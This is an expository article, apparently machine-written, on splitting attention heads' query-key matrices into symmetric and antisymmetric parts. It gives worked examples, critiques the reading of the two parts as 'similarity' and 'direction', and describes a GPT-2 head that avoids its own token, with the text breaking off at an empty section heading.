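# Splitting Attention's Query-Key Matrix into Symmetric and Antisymmetric Parts

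## What the split is and what it is meant to show

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the token vector, which it revises layer by layer. Most of the arithmetic in a layer treats each token separately. The exception is attention, which moves information from one token's vector to another's. Units called attention heads carry out this step, and a model has from a few dozen to well over a thousand of them.

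How strongly an attention head connects two tokens depends on a single square matrix, the query-key matrix. Every square matrix is the sum of a symmetric matrix and an antisymmetric one, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups of researchers split the query-key matrix this way. They interpreted the symmetric part as matching tokens that resemble each other, and the antisymmetric part as carrying order or direction. The split itself is undisputed undergraduate algebra, but this interpretation of the two parts is open to dispute.

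### From token vectors to an attention pattern

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) set out the design that most attention heads still follow. A head has two learned weight matrices, W_Q and W_K. It computes a query, q_i = W_Q^T x_i, from the vector x_i of token i, and a key, k_j = W_K^T x_j, for every token j. Queries and keys have far fewer entries than the token vectors. The dot product of q_i and k_j is large when the key matches the query.

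The head divides these dot products by a constant (the square root of the number of entries in a key vector) and applies the softmax, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. This gives token i a positive share for each token it can attend to. The shares sum to one and are called the attention pattern. The head uses them to take a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, then multiplies that average by another matrix and adds the result to token i's vector. Models that generate text also apply a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

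Writing out the dot product shows what matters for the pattern:

q_i · k_j = (W_Q^T x_i)^T (W_K^T x_j) = x_i^T W_Q W_K^T x_j = x_i^T W x_j

The query-key matrix is the product W = W_Q W_K^T, and x_i^T W x_j is token i's attention score for token j. In the base Transformer of 2017, a token vector had 512 entries and a query or key had 64, so W was a 512-by-512 matrix of rank at most 64.

W_Q and W_K affect the score only through their product, W_Q W_K^T. Replacing W_Q with W_Q G and W_K with W_K (G^-1)^T, for any invertible 64-by-64 matrix G, changes the queries and keys but leaves every score the same, because G cancels in the product. Someone who studies W_Q by itself is therefore partly studying arbitrary details of how training turned out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyzes small transformers using the merged matrix for this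 kind of reason, and later work on the split starts from the same matrix. Real models keep the two thin matrices separate only because multiplying them out would waste computation.

### The algebra

The function B(x, y) = x^T W y takes two vectors and returns a number, and it is linear in each of them separately: double x and the result doubles, and likewise for y. Mathematicians call such a function a bilinear form. The ordinary dot product is the case where W is the identity matrix. Swapping x and y makes no difference to a dot product, but it usually does make a difference to x^T W y, and the split measures how much. Define

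S = (W + W^T)/2 and N = (W - W^T)/2

so that W = S + N. The symmetric part S equals its own transpose and gives a pair of tokens the same score in both directions. The skew part N (also called antisymmetric) equals minus its transpose, so its score changes sign when the two tokens swap roles. In terms of scores, S contributes the average of the two directions and N contributes half the difference.

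This split is unique. If W = A + C with A symmetric and C antisymmetric, then transposing gives W^T = A - C. Adding the two equations gives A = S, and subtracting them gives C = N.

The squared size of W, written ‖W‖², is the sum of its squared entries, and it equals ‖S‖² + ‖N‖². Expanding ‖S + N‖² gives ‖S‖² + ‖N‖² plus twice the sum of all products S_ij N_ij. That sum is zero because the (i, j) and (j, i) terms cancel, since S_ij = S_ji and N_ij = -N_ji, and the diagonal of N is zero.

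A token's skew score with itself, x^T N x, is always zero. A number equals its own transpose, so x^T N x = x^T N^T x, and this equals -x^T N x because N^T = -N. The score a token gives an exact copy of itself therefore comes only from S.

Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, condensed the balance between the parts into one number, the symmetry score:

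s = (‖S‖² - ‖N‖²)/‖W‖²

The score s is 1 for a symmetric matrix, -1 for a skew one and 0 for an even split. (The paper's printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which would give a symmetric matrix a score of 2 and contradicts the stated range of -1 to 1.) The score can be computed directly from W, without splitting it first. The sum of the products W_ij W_ji is the trace of W², so expanding the definitions gives ‖S‖² = (‖W‖² + Tr(W²))/2 and ‖N‖² = (‖W‖² - Tr(W²))/2. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by ‖W‖² gives s = Tr(W²)/‖W‖².

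Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, use the ratio of the sizes instead. The skew-to-symmetric ratio is ρ = ‖N‖/‖S‖, which passes 1 when the skew part is the larger. Since the symmetric share of ‖W‖² is (1 + s)/2 and the skew share is (1 - s)/2, the two measures convert by

ρ² = (1 - s)/(1 + s)

O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, reports the symmetric share itself, which he calls symmetric energy, and calculates its expected value for random weights. If W_Q and W_K hold independent random numbers from a bell curve, the expected share is 1/2 + 1/(2d), where d is the length of a token vector. The expected value of s is then 1/d, or about 0.001 for a small model with d = 768. An untrained head therefore starts with an almost perfectly even split, so any clear lean toward one part in a trained head results from training.

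### A two-by-two example

Let W have rows (2, 2) and (0, 1). Then S has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and N has rows (0, 1) and (-1, 0). The squared sizes of S and N are 7 and 2, which add up to 9, the squared size of W. W² has trace 5, so s = 5/9, or about 0.56. The squared sizes of N and S give ρ² = 2/7, so ρ is about 0.53.

Suppose the head receives two tokens, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), with no mask and no scaling. Token a's scores are 2 for itself and 2 for b, while token b's are 0 for a and 1 for itself. Applying the softmax to these scores produces the first row of the table. The other two rows show the pattern that each part would produce alone.

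| Scores from | a attends to a / b | b attends to a / b |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| S alone | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| N alone | 0.27 / 0.73 | 0.27 / 0.73 |

In the last row, both tokens put 73% of their attention on b under N alone, which is a little surprising because N's scores flip sign between a and b, as the definition requires. The softmax depends only on the differences among one token's scores. Token a's skew scores are 0 for a and 1 for b, and token b's are -1 for a and 0 for b, so b's score is higher by 1 in both cases.

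### An older use, in tables

Statisticians were splitting square tables this way long before transformers existed. Gower developed a method for the skew part in *The analysis of asymmetry and orthogonality* (1977), and one of his models concerned flight times between cities under a prevailing wind. The symmetric part of such a table reflects distance and the skew part reflects the wind. In *Graphical Representation of Asymmetric Matrices* (1978), Constantine and Gower tried the idea on an artificial table. They took the distances between eight English towns, then lengthened journeys to the west and shortened journeys to the east. In their table, Norwich to Penzance is 412 and Penzance to Norwich is 366. The symmetric part for that pair is 389, and one can draw a map from the symmetric values for all the towns. The skew part for the pair is 23 going west and -23 going east.

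Here the skew part has its simplest possible form, w_i - w_j, where w is a single number for each town (in this case, how far east it lies). This form puts the towns in order, but it is a special case. Constantine and Gower show that any skew matrix is a sum of pieces, each of which places the items as points on a plane. Within each piece, the entry for a pair is proportional to the area of the triangle that the two points form with the origin, and its sign depends on whether the turn from the first point to the second is clockwise or anticlockwise. When the points fall on a line, the areas reduce to w_i - w_j and the items have a ranking. Three points spaced evenly around the origin give a table that is purely skew but has no ranking, because the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, as in rock-paper-scissors.

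Gower's tables also used a unit that was the same in every row, minutes of flight time, so it made sense to compare an outward flight with the return. The split compares attention scores across rows in the same way, but in a head each row goes through its own softmax. Elhage and colleagues noted in passing that query-key weights are therefore not comparable between different query vectors, and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

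### The reading, and three meanings of "direction"

Jamil and Kapadia call the symmetric part (S) filtering and describe it as mutual relevance, "an undirected similarity score". They call the antisymmetric part (N) routing and say it sends information directionally between positions. On this account, S matches similar tokens and N encodes order or direction.

The first half of this interpretation goes further than the algebra supports, because a symmetric matrix scores tokens mutually but doesn't necessarily measure their similarity. The matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) is symmetric, yet it gives the token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) a score of 1 with each other and 0 with themselves, so it matches different tokens. The negative of the identity matrix is also symmetric, and it lowers the scores of similar tokens. O'Desky proved that for almost any choice of query and key weights, provided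 keys have at most half as many entries as token vectors, S has exactly as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. (A negative eigenvalue marks a direction along which S lowers the score of two tokens that agree.) The two counts were equal in all 9,512 heads that O'Desky examined. The positive eigenvalues can still be much larger overall than the negative ones, in which case "similarity" is a fair summary, but one has to check.

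"Direction" is murkier, because the literature uses the word for at least three things.

A token's role in attention is whether it supplies the query or the key. The antisymmetric part, N, depends on role by definition, because its score changes sign when two tokens swap roles. This follows from the algebra, so it needs no experiment and is not evidence about language.

Another sense of direction is text order, meaning which token comes first. The skew part N contains no positions, so it can favour earlier tokens only if the token vectors carry position or the model brings it in some other way, as rotary position encoding does by rotating queries and keys. Saponati and colleagues start from this sense when they write that text-generating models have directional matrices, because such models learn to predict each token from the ones before it. Their directionality score, however, compares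 the unusually large rows of W with its unusually large columns. The score is zero for a purely symmetric matrix, because each row has the same size as the matching column. It is also zero for a purely skew matrix, where each column is the matching row with its signs reversed. Evidence about large columns is therefore not evidence about the skew part.

The remaining sense is the flow of information. Elhage and colleagues describe a head as moving information from a source token to a destination token. The destination supplies the query and the source supplies the key, so information moves from the key token to the query token in every head, including one where N is zero. Jamil and Kapadia use this sense when they describe the skew part as a set of flows between sources and sinks, which moves attention around without creating or destroying any. In their example, the skew part adds 2.0 to token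 0's score for attending to token 1 and subtracts 2.0 from token 1's score for attending to token 0. Their description is correct for scores, but the softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to one separately, so nothing that token 1 loses passes to token 0. In the two-by-two example above, N alone drew both tokens' attention to b rather than sending it from one token to the other and back.

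### Weights, scores or pattern

A paper that reports a split may have split any of three objects, and the results need not agree.

The weights are the first candidate for splitting, and splitting them requires no input text. Saponati and colleagues add up the query-key matrices of all the heads in a layer and split the sum, so they get one result per layer. O'Desky splits each head's W separately.

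Jamil and Kapadia do this too, but they also run texts through the model and split the table of scores, which has one row and one column per token. If X is the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, the table is X W X^T, its symmetric part is X S X^T and its skew part is X N X^T. The sizes of these parts don't match the sizes of S and N, because the token vectors in a text lie largely along some directions of the token space and hardly at all along others. In the extreme case where all the token vectors are multiples of a single vector, the skew scores are zero however large N is, by the same argument that makes x^T N x zero. A value of ρ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes weights or scores.

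Splitting the attention pattern is a bigger change. The softmax exponentiates the sum of the S and N scores, so the share of attention that token i gives token j is proportional to exp(S score) times exp(N score). The symmetric part of the pattern is therefore not the pattern that S alone would produce. Symmetric scores can even produce an asymmetric pattern, because each row is normalized separately and two tokens with the same score for each other may have different other scores in their rows.

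### What a faithful explanation would need

An explanation of an attention head is faithful if its parts correspond to what the head computes, so that changing a part changes the head's behaviour as the explanation predicts. To be faithful in this sense, the split must meet three requirements.

Each part should predict a head's behaviour. If S matches similar tokens, then on texts not used to form the hypothesis, a head with a large and mostly positive S should attend to tokens like the current one. If N encodes text order, its scores should vary with position.

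Removing a part should have the predicted effect. Worse performance alone is not enough, because deleting almost anything from a trained model makes it worse. In a fair test, researchers would predict which behaviour will disappear and which will stay, then compare the result with deleting an equally large random piece. By O'Desky's theorem, the symmetric part S usually has twice the rank of W, so deleting the antisymmetric part N leaves a head that no W_Q and W_K of the original width could produce. The rest of the model was therefore never trained with such a head.

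The parts should also not depend on choices that leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Some of these choices are harmless. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space of token vectors, and every matrix that reads or writes them, does not affect what the model does. S and N rotate too but keep their sizes, so s and ρ do not change.

Stretching the token vectors along one coordinate can change ρ without changing any score. In the two-by-two example, doubling the second coordinate of every token vector and adjusting W to compensate gives W the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0.25). The scores stay the same, but ρ falls from 0.53 to 0.33. A similar problem arises whenever a model rescales its token vectors just before they enter a head, because analysts can either multiply that rescaling into W or leave it out. Splitting the scores instead of the weights avoids this problem.

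The symmetry score can change even when the head's behavior does not. Adding the same amount to all the scores that one token gives has no effect on its softmax. If we take W with rows (2, 2) and (0, 1) again and add 2 to both entries of the second row, token b gives scores of 2 and 3 instead of 0 and 1, and the attention pattern does not change. The same is true for any token vectors whose coordinates sum to one. But the new matrix, with rows (2, 2) and (2, 3), is symmetric, so the skew part has disappeared and the symmetry score has risen from 0.56 to 1.

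In real heads that add a bias, a fixed vector, to their keys, the bias shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount and so never affects the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues note that biases can be folded into the weights by giving every token vector an extra coordinate that always equals one. Splitting the enlarged matrix then gives values of s and ρ that depend partly on numbers with no effect on attention. O'Desky's version avoids this by leaving out the bias and splitting only the part of the score that involves both token vectors, but it doesn't handle token vectors that themselves share a common component. Stretching and shifting don't affect the attention pattern, but splitting the pattern instead loses the direct link to S and N.

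## Four small heads worked by hand

A head built by hand computes a known function, so one can test the similarity-and-direction reading by splitting the head's matrix and checking whether S captures similarity and N captures direction. Trained heads make poor test cases because nobody knows in advance what they compute.

Mehta (2025), in *Self-Attention as Distributional Projection*, writes that symmetric scores imply that two tokens influence each other equally, and that distinguishing cause from effect and subject from object in language requires asymmetric scores.

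One head matches similar tokens, another links adjectives to nouns, a third prefers certain tokens as keys, and the fourth attends to the previous token. None of them has a causal mask. For the attention patterns below, we multiply every score by 4 before the softmax, because scores of 0 and 1 would give rather flat patterns.

### Matching similar tokens

The simplest query-key matrix is the identity, W = I, which makes the score the ordinary dot product x_i · x_j. The identity equals its own transpose, so N is zero and s is 1. In a text of four tokens with orthonormal vectors (of length one and at right angles to each other), each token puts 95% of its attention on itself. The head matches similar tokens using only S, as the reading predicts.

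A real head can't have W = I, because the rank of W is at most r, the number of entries in a key. But it can come close if W_Q and W_K are the same matrix, with orthonormal columns. The head then compares tokens along only r directions, and W is still symmetric.

However, a dot product measures similarity only among vectors of equal length. The vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself and 2 with (2, 1), so it would attend more to (2, 1) than to a copy of itself. Most models reduce this problem by normalising token vectors just before they enter a head. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) describes the two common methods geometrically. RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, which puts all vectors on a sphere. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the mean of the vector's entries. On a sphere, a higher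 dot product always means a smaller distance. Learned gains may then stretch the sphere, which brings back some of the problem.

Heads like this one occur in trained models. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found that in most heads they examined, W is roughly the sum of a low-rank matrix that acts on positional information, a diagonal matrix, and noise. A diagonal matrix is symmetric, though any negative entries in it lower the attention scores between similar tokens.

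### A one-way link

In the next head, adjectives attend to nouns and nothing else happens. Let u and v be orthonormal directions in token space that mark adjectives and nouns, respectively, and set W = u v^T. The score from token i to token j is (u · x_i)(v · x_j), which is 1 when i is an adjective and j is a noun, and 0 otherwise.

W² is u (v · u) v^T, which is zero because u and v are at right angles. So Tr(W²) = 0 and s = 0, an exactly even split:

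S = (u v^T + v u^T)/2 and N = (u v^T - v u^T)/2

S and N each give the adjective a score of 1/2 for the noun. In the other direction, S gives the noun a score of 1/2 for the adjective and N gives it -1/2, so the two cancel in W. The table shows the patterns for a text with one adjective, one noun and one other word whose vector is at right angles to the other two.

| Scores from | Adjective attends to adjective / noun / other | Noun attends to adjective / noun / other |
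|---|---|---|
| W | 0.02 / 0.96 / 0.02 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |
| S alone | 0.11 / 0.79 / 0.11 | 0.79 / 0.11 / 0.11 |
| N alone | 0.11 / 0.79 / 0.11 | 0.06 / 0.47 / 0.47 |

Under S alone, nouns attend to adjectives as strongly as adjectives attend to nouns, while under N alone, nouns avoid adjectives. In the original head, nouns spread their attention evenly. This is a problem for interpreting S as the undirected part, because half of this head is in S even though the head is about as directional as possible.

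Deleting N from this head would weaken the link from adjective to noun and create a link from noun to adjective that the head never had. S holds as much of the original link as N does, and some of any drop in performance may come from the new link. A researcher who saw performance drop after deleting N could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that N held the directional link.

The split is even only when the two vectors are perpendicular. For any unit vectors u and v, W = u v^T has s = (u · v)², the squared cosine of the angle between them. Since s is never negative, the skew part of a single link is never larger than the symmetric part.

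A matrix can hold many links at once. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat weight matrices as associative memories, meaning sums of terms like u v^T, one for each pair of things that the matrix connects. With random vectors in a high-dimensional space, which are nearly at right angles, the terms barely interfere. Suppose a head links feature i to feature j with strength a_ij, and the feature vectors are orthonormal. Then

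s = (sum of a_ij a_ji) / (sum of a_ij²)

If no feature links to itself and no link has a counterpart in reverse, then s = 0, however many links there are. Reaching s = -1 requires every attraction from i to j to be matched by an equally strong repulsion from j to i, which makes "purely skew" a much stranger property than "purely one-way".

Mehta compares "the river flooded the bank" with "the bank flooded the river" and notes that a symmetric matrix can't distinguish subject from object. That is correct, but an asymmetric matrix can't either if the token vectors carry no position. The score from "river" to "bank" is the same in both sentences because the two vectors and W are the same. Only position, or context added by earlier layers, can separate the sentences (Mehta does add positions, as a separate step). In another example, Mehta starts from symmetric co-occurrence counts for "river",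 "bank" and "flooded" and divides each row by its sum. "River" and "bank" then have unequal influence on each other despite their equal scores, because "bank" gets 44% of the "river" row while "river" gets 57% of the "bank" row.

### A preference for certain keys

Some heads favour certain tokens regardless of the query. In a head where every token attends to the full stop, for example, the score depends only on the key and could be b · x_j, where the vector b picks out full stops.

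A query-key matrix can produce this score only if the token vectors have something in common. Suppose there is a direction u such that u · x = 1 for every token vector x. Then W = u b^T gives the score (u · x_i)(b · x_j) = b · x_j, as required. The transpose, b u^T, gives b · x_i, which depends only on the query.

Query-only terms have no effect on attention because they add the same amount c to every score in a row, and the factor exp(c) cancels in the softmax. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, points out that standard software relies on this cancellation to prevent overflow, subtracting the largest score in each row before exponentiating.

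So one can add or subtract b u^T freely. The matrix u b^T + b u^T is symmetric and gives the score b · x_j + b · x_i. The matrix u b^T - b u^T is skew and gives b · x_j - b · x_i. For a text with one full stop (b · x = 1) and two other words (b · x = 0), the scores before multiplying by 4 are:

| Scores given by | Symmetric matrix: to full stop / word / word | Skew matrix: to full stop / word / word |
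|---|---|---|
| The full stop | 2 / 1 / 1 | 0 / -1 / -1 |
| Either word | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |

In every row of both columns, the full stop's score is 1 higher than each word's. After the softmax, every token gives 96% of its attention to the full stop and 2% to each word. The two heads therefore have identical attention patterns, even though on the reading one computes mutual relevance and the other computes direction.

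There is a whole family in between. The matrix u b^T + t b u^T gives this same pattern for any number t. If u and b are at right angles, its symmetry score is

s = 2t/(1 + t²)

which runs from -1 at t = -1, through 0 at t = 0, to 1 at t = 1. The symmetry score can take any value it is capable of taking without the slightest change in what the head does.

In general, adding c u^T to W, for any vector c, changes only the terms that depend on the query alone. The earlier two-by-two example used u = (1, 1) and c = (0, 2), which added 2 to both entries of the second row and made the matrix symmetric.

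Real token vectors also share a direction in this way in models that use LayerNorm with learned gains and biases, such as GPT-2. LayerNorm first produces a vector z whose entries sum to zero, then multiplies each entry z_k by a gain g_k and adds a bias h_k to give the token vector x. Let u be the vector with entries 1/g_k. Then u · x is the sum of the z_k, which is zero, plus the sum of the h_k/g_k, which is the same for every token. If that second sum isn't zero, we can rescale u so that u · x is exactly 1 for every token.

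Analysts can instead multiply the gains into W and treat the biases separately, so that the head's input is z. This removes the shared direction, but the scores still don't fully determine W. Because the entries of z sum to zero, adding the same number to every entry in a row of W changes s without changing any score. The sensible fix is to remove the part of W that acts on the all-ones direction before splitting W.

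Models without exact shared directions usually have an approximate one. Song and Zhong write each token vector as a global mean, plus an average effect of its position, plus an average effect of its text, plus a remainder. Call the global mean m and the rest y. The score is then

x_i^T W x_j = m^T W m + y_i^T W m + m^T W y_j + y_i^T W y_j

The first two terms on the right don't affect the softmax. The third is a preference for certain keys, determined by the vector W^T m. Because W^T = S - N, this vector equals S m - N m. Apart from the pairwise term y_i^T W y_j, the attention pattern depends only on this difference, so the preference has no unique split between S and N. Song and Zhong set the global mean to zero for convenience when they decompose scores, which leaves out all such preferences.

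Key preferences can also come from outside W. A bias on the keys has no effect, as noted earlier, but a bias on the queries adds a term that *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) describes as computing attention "solely based on key content". Menary and colleagues prove that a model without biases can reproduce whatever the query bias contributes if its token vectors contain a constant direction. The same preference may therefore come from W in one model and from a query bias in another.

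### Attending to the previous token

A head that attends to the previous token is the natural place to look for text order. Let the vector p_i represent position i, and suppose for now that these vectors are orthonormal. Bietti and colleagues write the head as

W = p_2 p_1^T + p_3 p_2^T + p_4 p_3^T + ...

so that position i gives a score of 1 to position i - 1 and 0 to all others. These are one-way links again, so s = 0. S gives 1/2 to both neighbours, while N gives 1/2 to the previous token and -1/2 to the next. In a text of five tokens, the third token attends as follows (a causal mask would hide tokens 4 and 5 and change the comparison).

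| Scores from | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 (itself) | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| S alone | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| N alone | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

This is the best case for the reading so far. S picks out both neighbours equally, and N distinguishes the previous one from the next. More generally, if a score depends only on the offset i - j, then S contains the part that stays the same when the offset changes sign, and N contains the part that changes sign with it. This separates distance from order, but the head needs both S and N to attend to the previous token, and they contribute equally to that token's score.

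A natural score for a head that encodes only order is i - j, where i is the query's position and j is the key's. This score is positive for earlier tokens, negative for later ones, and entirely skew. The softmax drops i, which depends only on the query, and leaves -j, so every token attends most to the start of the text. The symmetric score -(i + j) gives an identical pattern. Gower read the same kind of ranking off the skew part of a table of flight times. In an attention head, the ranking becomes a preference for certain keys.

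The assumption of orthonormal positions also matters a great deal. It roughly holds in the small models of Bietti and colleagues, who gave positions fixed random vectors. But Song and Zhong studied pretrained models and found that GPT-2's position vectors, averaged over texts, lie along a smooth curve, often a spiral, that occupies only about 11 dimensions. Neighbouring positions have very similar vectors.

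A circle is the simplest smooth curve. Put position i at the angle iθ, so that p_i = (cos iθ, sin iθ), and let W be the rotation by θ that carries each position onto the next. The score from i to j is

cos((i - j - 1)θ) = cos θ cos((i - j)θ) + sin θ sin((i - j)θ)

It is highest when j = i - 1 (or a whole number of turns away from there). The first term on the right comes from S and the second from N, and the symmetry score is s = cos 2θ. This score is 0.98 if a full turn takes 63 positions, 0 if it takes eight, and -1 if it takes four.

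A head with the same peak, one token back, can be almost wholly symmetric, evenly split or wholly skew, depending on how the model represents position. When neighbouring positions have nearly the same vector, the matrix for attending to the previous position differs from the matrix for attending to the current one by a small skew correction. One slow circle gives a very broad peak, so a real head would need to combine several circles with different speeds. Its s would then be the average of cos 2θ over the circles, weighted by the square of how strongly the head uses each one.

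In GPT-2 the slowly varying components dominate. Song and Zhong also looked at the part of each head's scores that comes from position alone. In more than 43% of heads, this part was highest at the token's own position for over 80% of positions. They argue that smoothness explains why so many heads attend locally, because if a token's own position scores highest, nearby positions must score nearly as high. Such a head could easily have a positive s without matching tokens by meaning.

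### Matching tokens without symmetry

Previous-token heads are best known as half of a mechanism that lets a model continue a pattern it has seen once. The other half is an induction head in a later layer. In the text "Ada Lovelace met Ada", the mechanism predicts "Lovelace" as the next word. The previous-token head copies information about each word into the vector of the word after it, so the vector for "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before. The induction head then lets the final "Ada" attend to whichever token has a record of "Ada" in its vector.

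In Bietti and colleagues' setup, the induction head's matrix has s close to 0, even though the head matches identical words and so should be symmetric on the reading. The previous-token head uses its value and output weights to transform its copy of each word before adding it to the next token. Bietti and colleagues therefore write the induction head's matrix as a sum of terms e_k c_k^T, one for each word k, where e_k is the word's usual vector and c_k is the transformed copy. The transformation is random, which puts c_k nearly at right angles to e_k, so the matrix is again a set of one-way links.

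Under W, the final "Ada" gives a score of 1 to "Lovelace" and 0 to the other words. Under S alone, it gives 1/2 to both "Lovelace" and "met", because S adds the reverse match, between the record that the final "Ada" carries ("met") and the word "met". Under N alone, it gives 1/2 to "Lovelace" and -1/2 to "met". The split divides this similarity function equally between S and N because the similar things are stored in different places in the token vector.

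Training can find these matrices. Bietti and colleagues built sequences of characters in which certain trigger characters always precede a partner chosen afresh for each sequence. An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted the partners with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied, against about 55% for a one-layer model. The researchers then simplified the model by fixing W_Q to the identity, so that W was a single trained matrix. After training, the matrices mostly paired each position and each word with the one the formulas prescribe, and accuracy on the partners was nearly perfect. The previous-token matrix learned early positions much faster than late ones, probably because attending to a trigger's first appearance is usually enough.

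### What a random head looks like

Several of these carefully designed heads have s = 0, and so, very nearly, does a head that has learned nothing.

O'Desky calculated an expected value of 1/d for s = Tr(W²)/‖W‖². The numerator is the sum of all products W_ij W_ji. If the entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ², the products with i ≠ j average to zero. The d diagonal terms contribute dσ² on average, while ‖W‖² averages d²σ², so the ratio is 1/d. Real heads start with random W_Q and W_K, which makes the entries of W dependent on each other, but the same terms average to zero and the ratio is still 1/d.

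Saponati and colleagues give 8/d for a random matrix in their appendix. The difference comes from an extra factor of 2 in their printed score and a missing factor of 1/4 in the sizes of the two parts. Either way, the score approaches zero as the model gets wider.

For individual random heads, s varies around this average with a standard deviation of about √2/d, which is about 0.002 for d = 768. A trained head with s = 0.05 is therefore far outside the range expected by chance, even though 0.05 looks small.

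A large skew part isn't evidence that a head has learned direction, because an untrained head also has an even split. One-way links leave s at 0, so a head can learn a great deal without changing s. Telling a learned one-way head from an untrained one requires looking at which token vectors W connects.

### Twice the rank, and equal numbers of eigenvalues

The adjective-noun head needs only one query direction and one key direction, so W has rank 1. Its symmetric part has rank 2. Let a = (u + v)/√2 and c = (u - v)/√2. Then

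S = (a a^T - c c^T)/2

so S has one eigenvalue of 1/2 and one of -1/2. Its eigenvectors are "adjective plus noun" and "adjective minus noun". Someone who tried to interpret these as features would be looking at artefacts of the split, since the head itself reads adjectives and nouns separately.

O'Desky's theorem covers larger heads, and one can prove it in a few lines. Write A for W_Q and B for W_K, each with r columns, and suppose all 2r columns are linearly independent, which requires 2r to be at most d. Place the two matrices side by side as [A B]. Then

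W + W^T = A B^T + B A^T = [A B] J [A B]^T

where J is the 2r-by-2r matrix that swaps the first r coordinates with the last r. J leaves any vector of the form (x, x) unchanged and reverses any vector of the form (x, -x), so it has r eigenvalues of 1 and r of -1.

By Sylvester's law of inertia (1852), M J M^T has the same numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues as J if M is invertible. The matrix [A B] isn't square, but we can add d - 2r columns to make it invertible and pad J with zeros to match, without changing the product. S therefore has r positive eigenvalues, r negative ones and d - 2r zeros. The base Transformer of 2017 has d = 512 and r = 64, so its S has 64 positive, 64 negative and 384 zero eigenvalues.

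For the skew part N, only the sign of one block of J changes. The new matrix is still invertible, so N also has rank 2r. Splitting a head of rank r therefore gives two matrices of rank 2r.

We can learn little about a head from the equal counts of positive and negative eigenvalues, because they follow from the shape of the matrices and would be the same in a random head. The sizes of the eigenvalues are more informative. For a single link between unit vectors whose cosine is 0.9, the eigenvalues of S are 0.95 and -0.05. There is one of each sign, as the theorem requires, but the negative one is so small that the head is very nearly a similarity head. The negative eigenvalues vanish completely only when W_Q and W_K span the same directions, as in the exact similarity head, where the independence assumption fails. For a GPT-2 head that avoids its own token, any evidence must likewise come from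 the sizes of the negative eigenvalues.

### Which functions stay whole

The split puts a function entirely in one part when every link has a counterpart of equal strength in the opposite direction. The function is in S if the counterpart has the same sign. The main example is matching similar tokens along shared directions, and mutual avoidance is another. If the signs are opposite, the function is in N. This would happen in a head where adjectives attend to nouns and nouns avoid adjectives, or where three types form a cycle and each favours the next and avoids the one before.

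A one-way link has no counterpart in the reverse direction, so the split puts half of it in S and half in N. This happens in the adjective-noun head, the previous-token head with orthonormal positions, and the induction head. For key preferences, the division isn't even fixed, since they can be moved between S and N without changing attention.

The symmetry score s reflects how much of a head is similarity matching more accurately than the sizes of S and N do. Suppose a head combines matching with one-way links, on orthonormal features and with no key preferences. All of the matching goes into S, while the links divide equally between S and N, so subtracting ‖N‖² from ‖S‖² cancels the links and leaves only the matching. If matching and links each make up half of ‖W‖², then S has three quarters of the total, because it includes half of the links, and N has one quarter. The score is 3/4 - 1/4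 = 1/2, which is exactly the share that the matching contributes.

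## A GPT-2 head that avoids its own token

A head that matches similar tokens should give its highest score to an exact copy of the current token, as it would if its query-key matrix were the identity. GPT-2 small, a text-generating model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 heads, has a head that attends to similar tokens but not to identical ones. In this head, L1H5 (layer 1, head 5, counting from zero), "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse", and "Monday" attends to "Tuesday" and "Friday", but "dog" doesn't attend to itself or to any other "dog" in the text. When a text has no other word from the same category, the token attends to a special marker at the start of the text.

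In 2025, a short capstone project at ARENA, a training programme in AI alignment research, traced this behaviour to the symmetric part of the head's query-key matrix.

### Isolating the behaviour

The researchers shuffled colours, animals, moods and numbers into a nonsense prompt that repeated some of the words. For each token, they listed the tokens it should attend to if the description above is right, so "purple" should attend to "blue" but not to "cat" or another "purple". They scored each head by summing the share of attention each token gave to its listed tokens, taking the negative natural logarithm of that sum, and averaging over tokens. A perfect head scores 0. A token that gives half its attention to the listed tokens contributes 0.69, and one that gives a tenth contributes 2.30. L1H5 scored far lower than the model's other heads.

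Next they used mean ablation to find which parts of the model L1H5 relies on. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over tokens, which removes whatever differs from one token to the next. Four components feed this head: the token embeddings (a learned vector for each vocabulary entry), the position embeddings (a learned vector for each position), the attention heads of layer 0, and MLP 0, which processes each token separately in layer 0. Only the token embeddings and MLP 0 mattered.

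Ablating all the attention heads in layer 0 had almost no effect on the score, which rules out the possibility that L1H5 relies on one of them to detect repeated tokens. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) identifies head 0.5 as a detector of duplicate tokens, so it could have marked the second "purple" as a repeat, and L1H5 could then have avoided whatever carried the mark. The position result is less surprising, because positions in a shuffled prompt carry no information about categories. Position alone could at most explain why a token avoids itself, not why it avoids other copies.

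### A score for every pair of words

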